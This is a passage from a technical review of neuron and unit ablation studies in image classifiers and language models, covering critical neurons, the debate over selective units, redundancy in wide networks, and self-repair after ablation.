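To find their sets of neurons, Qin and colleagues added random noise to a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting from the top of the list, they then zeroed one more neuron at each step until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Three neurons were enough in Qwen2.5-72B, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.2 to about 22,400 and scores on seven benchmarks fell to zero. In Qwen2.5-32B it took 45, and perplexity rose only to 101. Qin and colleagues also broke the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model in which Subramanian and colleagues had zeroed the two largest weights without effect.

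Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B, which is 17.9 when the model is intact.

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Removing one neuron at a time would have made all four look unimportant. In the 3-billion-weight model, removing one of them even lowered perplexity very slightly. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that no single neuron can cause collapse. That may hold for these two models, but it is hard to reconcile with the single weights whose removal breaks Llama-7B and Mistral-7B.

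The last figure in the table is also too high to be explained by lost information alone. Llama-3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity is about 12 times higher, so it must be giving too much probability to wrong tokens, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A less disruptive replacement value might therefore have a much smaller effect, though probably not a negligible one.

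Lu and colleagues studied two models that describe pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They ranked neurons using 300 photographs from each of ten categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains, and tested on 100 others per category. Removing the same four neurons from LLaVA's language model, two near the start and two near the end, was enough to destroy its output in every category. In InstructBLIP, they had to remove between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the category.

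Lu and colleagues read this as a difference in robustness, but it may come from the ranking, since they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient. InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, where deleting one weight was enough to break the model. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same places after fine-tuning in the models they checked, so a far smaller set might well break InstructBLIP too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may not be the smallest possible.

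Siam and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a model specialised in one task depends on the units that respond most to that task. They ran 800 prompts from the target task (maths word problems or Python programming) and 800 from each of two other tasks, everyday conversation and answering questions about a passage. Each MLP unit's score was the difference between its average activation on the target task and on the others, divided by its standard deviation. Before any retraining, removing about the top 5% of units by score brought the models close to failure, and removing about 10% reduced target accuracy to zero. In the 7-billion-weight models, 10% is roughly 54,000 units, so this fragility is very different from a collapse after removing four units.

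Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of units instead reduced the 7-billion-weight maths model's accuracy from 94.5% to 92.2%. The smaller code model's accuracy fell much more, from 62.8% to 45.1%. In every model, random removal did more harm than removing the lowest-scoring units, so the score carries some information. But this comparison doesn't establish the main claim, that the top 10% are special. That would require knowing how much target accuracy remains after removing a random 10%.

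### Does the damage show what a unit does?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and ran three games on it: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors left all three games able to start, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game.

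Removing a transistor shows which games depend on it, but not what it does. The transistors form parts such as adders, which do the same simple job in any program, and one game may happen to need a part that the others don't. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the logic of lesion studies, that a transistor only Donkey Kong needs is a Donkey Kong transistor. The results are also unlikely to carry over to games that weren't tested.

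The objection applies directly to neural networks. If Lu and colleagues had tested only photographs of dogs, they could have reported finding four dog neurons. They could see that the damage was general because they tested ten categories and found that the network also failed on text without a picture. A random control can show that the chosen neurons matter more than typical ones, but not what they matter for.

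Jonas and Kording write that lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single mathematical operation, because the experimenter would know which function had failed. That is hard to arrange in an animal but fairly easy in a language model, where one can compare text that requires one ability with text that doesn't. Zhou and colleagues removed a waterfall unit and checked the effect on 365 kinds of scene, which is already a more specific test than three video games.

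Lu and colleagues compared the effects of zeroing neurons in two parts of LLaVA. When they zeroed 17% to 30% of the neurons in the vision encoder, which processes the picture, the model's descriptions no longer matched the pictures, but perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. Zeroing four neurons in the language model raised perplexity several thousandfold. The different failures show that the two parts differ in function, not only in importance.

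Siam and colleagues' results on the other tasks are their best evidence for the same reason. Removing the units that preferred maths or code destroyed the target skill but left answers about passages and everyday conversation relatively similar to the original model's. Removing the units with the opposite preference did more damage to those answers and less to the target skill. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it rules out the possibility that one set simply matters more for everything. But with only two comparison tasks, the results don't show whether the units that the maths models needed are specific to mathematics or serve any long answer that proceeds in steps.

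## Are units with a clear preference the ones that matter?

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether removing a unit with a clear preference, such as one that responds to waterfalls and little else, harms a network's performance. In image classifiers, such a unit often matters a great deal for a few classes but hardly at all for overall accuracy. How strongly the unit fires also matters, and recent work on language models has found the same.

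### Measuring a preference

Morcos and colleagues measured preference with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, took the highest of these class averages (μ_max) and the mean of all the others (μ_rest), and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

For a feature map, they first averaged the activation over all positions in the image. Suppose a unit in a digit classifier has an average activation of 6 on images of the digit 4 and an average of 2 on images of the other nine digits. Its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active only on 4s scores 1, and a unit with the same average on every digit scores 0.

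A unit with a low selectivity score can still be informative. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. Amjad and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two units are each either on or off, and the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half the images of each class, so its selectivity is 0. But fixing either unit at a constant reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

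The index is also a ratio, so a unit's overall level of activity cancels out. A unit that averages 0.06 on 4s and 0.02 on other digits has a selectivity of 0.5, the same as the first unit. If the two have equal outgoing weights, zeroing the first changes the next layer's input a hundred times as much as zeroing the second.

Morcos and colleagues then zeroed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss. In a fully connected digit classifier, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and they could remove many highly selective units with minimal effect. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing selective maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

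They repeated the comparison with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Mutual information also captures units that carry information about several classes at once. The results were similar, so the index's failure to detect such units doesn't explain the weak correlations.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful*" to a network, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading. These ablations don't fully support the first suggestion, because a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation effect only means that selective units tend to have smaller effects than the rest, not that their effects are negative, as a harmful unit's would be.

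### Counting the damage class by class

Zhou and colleagues replied by measuring the drop in accuracy on each class separately, as they did for the waterfall unit. In the same scene classifier, a version of the early convolutional network AlexNet, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

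Many other units in that layer behaved like the bed unit. For more than half of the layer's units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing more selective units tended to cause smaller drops in overall accuracy, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but larger drops on the class most affected.

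That second measure needs a control because, with 365 classes and 200 test images in each, some class is likely to lose a few points by chance, whatever the experimenter removes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of units, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. The worst drop was again picked from 365 classes, but these drops were smaller than for real units. Picking the worst of 365 results therefore does not fully explain the class-specific damage from removing a unit.

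A unit's preferences only roughly predict which class will be hurt most by removing it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network to predict the worst-hit class from each unit's selectivity for all the classes. On units from two other copies, it was right 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units. The bed unit shows how this can happen, since removing it hurt youth hostels more than bedrooms. A unit that detects an object can matter to every kind of scene containing that object, and perhaps most to scenes with few other clues.

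They also removed several units in sequence, choosing at each step the one whose removal would further reduce accuracy on a particular class the most. Averaged over classes, accuracy on the target class fell by about 28 points after 5 removals and by more than 40 after 10. Removing random units made almost no difference. Units chosen this way are bound to have a larger effect than random ones, so the informative result is how few of the layer's 256 units had to be removed.

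How far units specialise also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the network with dropout on that layer, removing any one of its units reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by much less. Information about a class was spread over many units, and fewer of them responded to a recognisable object or texture. Batch normalisation had a similar but milder effect.

### What happens when layers are pooled

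The negative correlation may also come partly from mixing layers, because units in later layers are generally both more selective and less harmful to remove. The table shows six invented units, three in each of two layers.

| Layer | Selectivity | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, more selective units matter more, with a rank correlation of 1. Over all six units, the correlation is −0.54. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues argue that it reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues.

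As evidence, they ranked units by a score, removed growing numbers of them in that order, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. They did this with two scores, mutual information and their own version of selectivity. Their selectivity score measures the KL divergence between a unit's distribution of activations on one class and its distribution on all classes, and takes the largest value over the classes.

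When Amjad and colleagues ranked both layers of their digit networks together, removing the units with the least mutual information first did more harm than random removal, and far more in networks trained with dropout. In the dropout networks, the harm may have reflected the units' layer rather than their low scores, because almost all of them were in the first layer, which extracts the general features that the second layer combines into class-specific ones. When each layer was ranked separately in ReLU networks, removing low-scoring units usually did less harm than random removal, and removing high-scoring units usually did more.

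There were exceptions. In the second layer of the networks trained on pictures of clothing, removing the least selective units did more harm than removing units at random. The relationship was weak in networks with batch normalisation or sigmoid units (whose outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1).

Some of the within-layer correlation also comes from units that hardly do anything. In the 250-unit third layer of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, only about 70 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, and removing all the others had a negligible effect. A score that separates active from inactive units will predict the ablation effect in such a layer, but that does not show that the active units with the clearest preferences matter more than the other active units.

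Pooling units across layers cannot explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found, because they also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. If Simpson's paradox were the whole explanation, the correlations within layers should have been positive. Two differences between the experiments may account for the rest. The CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, one of the settings in which Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship. Morcos and colleagues also correlated selectivity with the effects of single removals, whereas Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively, which does more damage in redundant networks.

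### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object to ablation as a method. Ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit. It can show that the trained network relies on a selective unit, but not that learning selective units was necessary or improved the network. A small effect is also ambiguous, since other units may share the same property and compensate for the loss.

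Their alternative was to change selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity)

The mean is taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so wide layers don't dominate. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

Without the selectivity penalty, an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy dropped below that level only when selectivity was reduced further. The penalty did not improve the accuracy of a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, but reducing that network's mean selectivity from 0.22 to nearly zero lowered its accuracy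 by only about 2 points.

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest α that Leavitt and Morcos tried. At α = 5, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was down to about 25%. They checked networks whose accuracy had already fallen and found that most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs. This ruled out the explanation that units had become selective by staying silent on almost every image.

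A network could also satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity across units. A weighted combination of units could prefer dogs even if each unit alone showed no preference. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved their preferences from units to combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity they could find hardly depended on the penalty.

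This is good evidence that image classifiers can work without strongly class-selective units, and sometimes work better. It doesn't overturn the results of Zhou and colleagues, because a bed unit can still be important in a network that has one, even though a network trained under the penalty works without it.

Both sides of this dispute mostly measured preferences for classes, which are only one kind of preference. A unit that detects wheels may clearly prefer them and still score low on class preference, because cars, lorries and bicycles all activate it. Evidence on features other than classes is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to the orientation of edges did more harm than removing less tuned ones. They also cite Donnelly and Roegiest, who removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model and found that the model could still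 detect sentiment about as well.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a stricter test for features. If a network relies on single units that detect curves, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity for curves. If it relies more on combinations of units, removing the combination that best represents curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. The random directions of Zhou and colleagues don't show which is true, because they were not chosen to represent a feature.

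### Preference combined with activity

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) took into account how active a unit is, which cancels out of the selectivity index. They studied four image classifiers trained on ImageNet and gave every unit two scores for each class. Selectivity was the unit's average activation on that class minus its average on other classes, with no division, and magnitude was its average activation overall. They sorted each layer's units into four bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

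They zeroed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. In all four networks, removing the group highest in both selectivity and magnitude did the most harm. In AlexNet, it usually did far more damage than removing any neighbouring group. The damage varied a lot between classes. Bookcases fell by almost 300 places when they removed such a group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer, whereas the junco, a small bird, never fell by more than 60, whichever group they removed.

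In AlexNet and VGG16, two of the four networks, units that were selective but not very active mattered little. This may help explain the weak correlations in earlier work, because a ranking by selectivity alone mixes the few units whose removal does damage with many that can be removed harmlessly. In the other two networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, more of the groups mattered, and in MobileNetV2 the very active groups consistently did.

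Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each group. A probe is a simple classifier trained to identify the class from the group's activations alone, and researchers often use probes to decide which units matter. The probes performed best on the groups with the strongest preferences, including preferences against the class. Removing most of these groups hardly affected the network's ability to recognise the class, so the network doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from a group.

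Hayne and colleagues replaced activations with zero, which may explain some of the active units' apparent importance. It can't explain all of it in AlexNet and VGG16, because removing groups that were very active but had no particular preference for a class harmed recognition of that class much less.

### Language models in 2026

In language models, many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of more specific features. Several papers from 2026 argue that this was premature, and that the neurons themselves are clear enough to study.

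*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October as a working hypothesis, makes the boldest claim, estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata examined the neurons rather than removing them, so the estimate doesn't show how much the model depends on those with one main job.

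Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by ablation. On every token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This shows that the weak activations contribute little to the predictions, even when there are thousands of them. Zeroing an activation that is already close to zero is also a small change. The result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the selection changes with every token, and a neuron that is weak on one may be among the strongest on the next.

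Their second experiment connects clarity with importance more directly. They wrote a short description of a neuron, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. They then measured how much these predicted activations repaired the damage from removing the neuron. Where the neuron was highly active, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that any such prediction could have repaired. A description of some incidental preference would have repaired very little. So for strong activations, at least, the part of a neuron's behaviour that people can describe is largely the part that the model uses. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on stronger activations, and that descriptions fit them more precisely. This recalls the selective and active groups of Hayne and colleagues.

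The 92.2% figure comes from one model and is not typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first experiment on 23 open models and measured the smallest share of neurons each model could keep on a token without the loss rising by more than 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed about 7.8% of the neurons in the experts it was using, or 320 out of 4,096 in each layer. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Whether larger models count as simpler therefore depends on whether one measures the share or the number of neurons needed.

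Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used gradients to find the neurons with the most influence on a behaviour, whatever those neurons seemed to represent. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Because they selected these neurons for their influence, the result can't show whether neurons with a clear preference are more influential than those without one.

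A neuron's preference may also look muddled only because researchers describe what activates it and not how it affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

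Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used the neurons' outputs to steer a model's behaviour. This worked about as well as steering methods that require training. Adding the output of a neuron with a clear meaning can therefore have a predictable effect, but this doesn't show that the model needs the neuron.

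When a model recalls a fact, a neuron can have a clear meaning and contribute to the right answer, yet the model may still give that answer without it. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, but it usually takes changes to many of them before the model gets the fact wrong.

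## Why does removing a unit often do so little?

Removing a unit may hardly change a network's output for several reasons. The network may have no use for the unit. The unit's output may be constant, or the unit may copy another unit or carry distinct information that the task doesn't require. Units in the next layer may be saturated, or later layers may compensate for the loss. The test data may also never activate the unit. The table gives a test for each explanation.

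| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Constant or dead | Measure how much its activation varies over a wide range of inputs. Fixing a constant unit at its mean changes nothing. |
| Copy of another unit | Look for a unit with matching activations. Delete one of the pair, add its outgoing weights to the other's and check that the output stays the same. |
| Distinct but surplus | Delete it, refit the next layer's weights and check that the network can still give every correct output. |
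| Saturation | Record the weighted sums that reach the next layer, with and without the unit. Check whether they stay in the flat part of the nonlinear function. |
| Self-repair | Remove it while holding all later components at their original outputs. If the output now changes more than under ordinary ablation, later components were offsetting the loss. |
| Unsuitable test data | Search a broader dataset for the inputs that activate it most, and measure its ablation effect on those. |

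### Constant, copied and surplus units

Sietsma and Dow's rule for constant units moves the units' contribution into the next layer's biases. They also had rules for units that copy others and for surplus units. Their 1988 and 1991 papers deal with binary units, which are either on or off. The designer inspects the trained network and decides what to delete. This takes some judgement because units are rarely exactly constant or alike.

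Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, replaces this inspection with a measurement. A unit counts as dead if replacing its activation with its mean hardly raises the loss. Evci deliberately killed units by giving one unit a very high learning rate for part of the training, and the unit usually stayed dead. A ReLU unit can die this way because, once its weighted sum is negative for every input, its activation and the gradient that would change its weights are always zero. But the loss can also stay the same when a unit's activation varies, if later layers don't use the variation. Evci's measurement therefore can't establish that a unit is constant, which requires looking at its activations.

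For copies, Sietsma and Dow's rule is to keep one unit and add up the outgoing weights. Suppose the activation of unit j always equals c times that of unit i, plus a constant d. Together they send unit k in the next layer

w_ik h_i + w_jk (c h_i + d) = (w_ik + c w_jk) h_i + d w_jk

Unit i can therefore replace unit j if its weight to unit k becomes w_ik + c w_jk and the bias of unit k rises by d w_jk. If the two units are identical, c is 1 and d is 0, so their weights add. If they are binary and always in opposite states, c is −1 and d is 1.

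Burkitt (1991), in *Optimization of the Architecture of Feed-forward Neural Networks with Hidden Layers*, made merging hidden units part of training. An extra layer sits between the hidden units and the output, and each of its units takes a weighted average of the hidden units. An added penalty pushes each average to put all its weight on one hidden unit, and pushes different averages towards the same one. Hidden units that end up with no weight in any average can then be removed, and averages that settled on the same hidden unit can be merged by adding their outgoing weights. Burkitt tested this on XOR, a task with two binary inputs where the output should be 1 if exactly one input is 1, which needs only two hidden units. Starting from 12, the method succeeded in 88% of runs. Of these, 75% ended with three hidden units, 13% with two and 12% with four. Most of the original units were therefore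 unnecessary, although the method seldom reached the two-unit minimum.

A surplus unit is harder to recognise because no other unit in its layer matches it. Sietsma and Dow's example has four training patterns and three binary units. Two binary units can take four combinations of states, enough to give each pattern its own, so one unit can be removed. But the next layer may still depend on it. In the made-up case below, h3 is on only when both other units are on.

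| Pattern | h1 | h2 | h3 | Correct output | h1 + h2 − 2h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With all three units, a weighted sum gives the correct output. Without h3, the other two units still represent each of the four patterns differently, but the task has become XOR. A single threshold unit, which turns on when w1 h1 + w2 h2 + b is above zero, cannot solve it. Pattern A requires b to be zero or less, while B and C require w2 + b and w1 + b to be positive. Adding the last two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or less, w1 + w2 + b must also be positive, so the unit wrongly turns on for pattern D. Sietsma and Dow allowed for this by adding layers, so their method tended to turn short, wide networks into longer, narrower ones.

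### When a redundant unit still has a large effect

Constant, copied and surplus units are all redundant in the sense that the network could do without them if the next layer were adjusted. Ablation doesn't adjust the next layer, so removing these units can still have a large effect.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prunable units, which can be removed without much change to the output, from units whose activations are weighted sums of other units' activations. It proves that a unit can be an exact copy of another without being prunable. If a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 is split into two copies with outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5, the copies together send the next layer the same signal as the original. But when their activation is 1, removing either copy changes that signal by about 50. A unit that resembles no other can also be perfectly prunable,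 if its outgoing weights are zero.

The three-unit network, whose output is min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, gives a less extreme example. Units 1 and 2 are copies on the input of interest, and removing either one has no effect. Halving their outgoing weights makes the sum inside the "min" exactly 1 and leaves the intact output at 1.3. Removing unit 1 then lowers the sum to 0.5 and the output to 0.8, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.25. The units are copies in both versions, so the zero effect in the original network came from saturation.

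Test data can hide an effect just as completely, for example when a unit that is active only on French is tested on English text. Averaging can also hide the effect of a unit that the model rarely uses. A unit that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 has an average ablation effect of 0.0002. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, allow for this by measuring each attention head on the 2% of tokens where it contributes most to the correct answer. This measures what the head does when the model uses it, but not how often the model uses it.

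### Wider networks have more to spare

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of the usual size to four times the usual size. To estimate how many units could be pruned, they removed random sets of units and found how large a set could be before more than 20% of the predicted labels changed. For this test they counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit. They also calculated how many combinations of units were needed to explain 95% of the variation in a layer's activations, and counted the remaining units as linearly dependent.

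Each time the width doubled, the number of prunable units and the number of linearly dependent units both more than doubled, except for linearly dependent units in one family of ImageNet classifiers and prunable units in a network trained on random labels. The number of other units also grew but less than doubled, so widening a network added some useful units along with many dispensable ones. The spread of the random starting weights affected the balance between the two kinds of dispensable units, with some versions of AlexNet gaining mostly prunable units and others mostly linearly dependent ones.

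Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) report in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* that, above a critical width, the units in the last hidden layer of convolutional networks split into groups that all carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. Beyond that width, the number of groups grows linearly with the width. If ten groups have equally strong noise, averaging them reduces the noise variance to a tenth of a single group's, and removing one group raises it only to a ninth. Removing a single unit, which is only part of a group, should matter even less.

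*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) tests networks that keep only a random subset of the units in their final hidden layer, with 500 subsets of each size. The full layers had 512 or 1,024 units. Above a critical size, a random subset performed much like a complete network whose final hidden layer had as many units as the subset.

Doimo and colleagues found this duplication only when training used regularisation and reached zero training error. Casper and colleagues found growing numbers of dispensable units without explicit regularisation, and even with random labels. The results are compatible because units can be linearly dependent without several groups of them repeating the same information, but they mean that no single training recipe accounts for all redundancy.

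Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, tries to locate redundant units by measuring how a layer changes the relations between its units. Wang records each unit's weighted sum and activation on a set of inputs, then builds a graph from the weighted sums that links units with similar response patterns, and a second graph from the activations. Comparing the two graphs shows where the relations between units change most. Wang scores each unit by how much it and its neighbours take part in this change, and treats low-scoring units as redundant.

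Wang tested the score by ablating units in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, without retraining it. On average, removing groups of high-scoring units lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing groups of low-scoring ones. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The score is computed from the layer alone, so it cannot show whether later units are saturated or would compensate for the removal. It is better suited to finding candidates for removal than to explaining why removing a particular unit had no effect.

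### How training changes the tolerance for removal

Redundancy also depends on what a network had to learn. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on datasets with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, which should use more of its capacity and leave fewer units to spare. They removed more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training data. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss.

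Networks trained on correct labels showed the same pattern. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, the five whose performance dropped least between training images and new images tolerated more removals than the five whose performance dropped most. In a separate comparison of 96 training configurations, the correlation between tolerance for removal and test accuracy was 0.914.

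Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout should protect a network from ablation only up to the fraction of units dropped in training, because the network needs only enough copies of its information to survive that fraction. Suppose a piece of information has three copies and any one of them is enough. Dropping a random 10% of units in training removes all three about 0.1% of the time, so a fourth copy would help little. Ablating 60% of units after training removes all three about 22% of the time.

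In digit classifiers trained with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, removing units up to the fraction used in training did little harm, whether the labels were correct or shuffled. Beyond that fraction, networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on correct labels. Networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust regardless of the dropout fraction used in training, so dropout's protection is limited mainly when a network has to memorise.

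Batch normalisation helped more generally. Convolutional networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 consistently tolerated far more removals than those trained without it. The feature maps in the batch-normalised networks were less selective for a single class but carried more information about the classes overall, which would make removing any one map less damaging.

### Self-repair in language models

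Removing a redundant unit can have little effect even if nothing else in the network changes. In self-repair, later components change their outputs after an ablation and partly compensate for it. This happens without retraining because the ablation changes the input to those components.

Measuring self-repair in a transformer requires separating two effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct word's logit. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how later components respond to the removal. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

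In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of ablation in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated whole attention layers, which are far larger than single units, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the total effect includes any disruption to later layers as well as the loss of the layer's direct contribution. At the middle layers, where later components compensated most, they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

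In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, but they lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that choice was gone. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair also occurred when they removed single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later parts of the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

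Part of the repair comes from the final layer normalisation, which amplifies everything that remains if removing a head shrinks the residual stream. When the scale it divides by changes from S to S′, the correct word's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, a head directly contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the normalisation scale so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other head or MLP has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. The change in scale also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation reduced the scale every time and resample ablation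 did so about 91% of the time.

Single neurons do some of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed one late attention head and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer. In over 40% of the cases, the neuron that responded most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect by itself. Such neurons often work by what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

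Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied repair after changes to single neurons. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found one or two neurons that did much of the work of judging whether a statement was true. They didn't simply delete these neurons. They varied the strength of the true-or-false signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict. The components included MLP neurons, parts of attention heads and combinations of neurons. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

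contribution = own part + γλ

A negative γ means that the component opposes the signal in normal operation and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative γ. The straight line also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well, whereas a component that switched on only after a loss would stay level at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components were opposing the signal all along, and that the apparent repair is this opposition weakening after the ablation. They studied a single task and chose components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold more generally.

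Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest. Differences between the interventions may account for much of the gap. Removing an entire head often shrinks the residual stream, but replacing one neuron's activation with its value on a matching statement doesn't necessarily do so.

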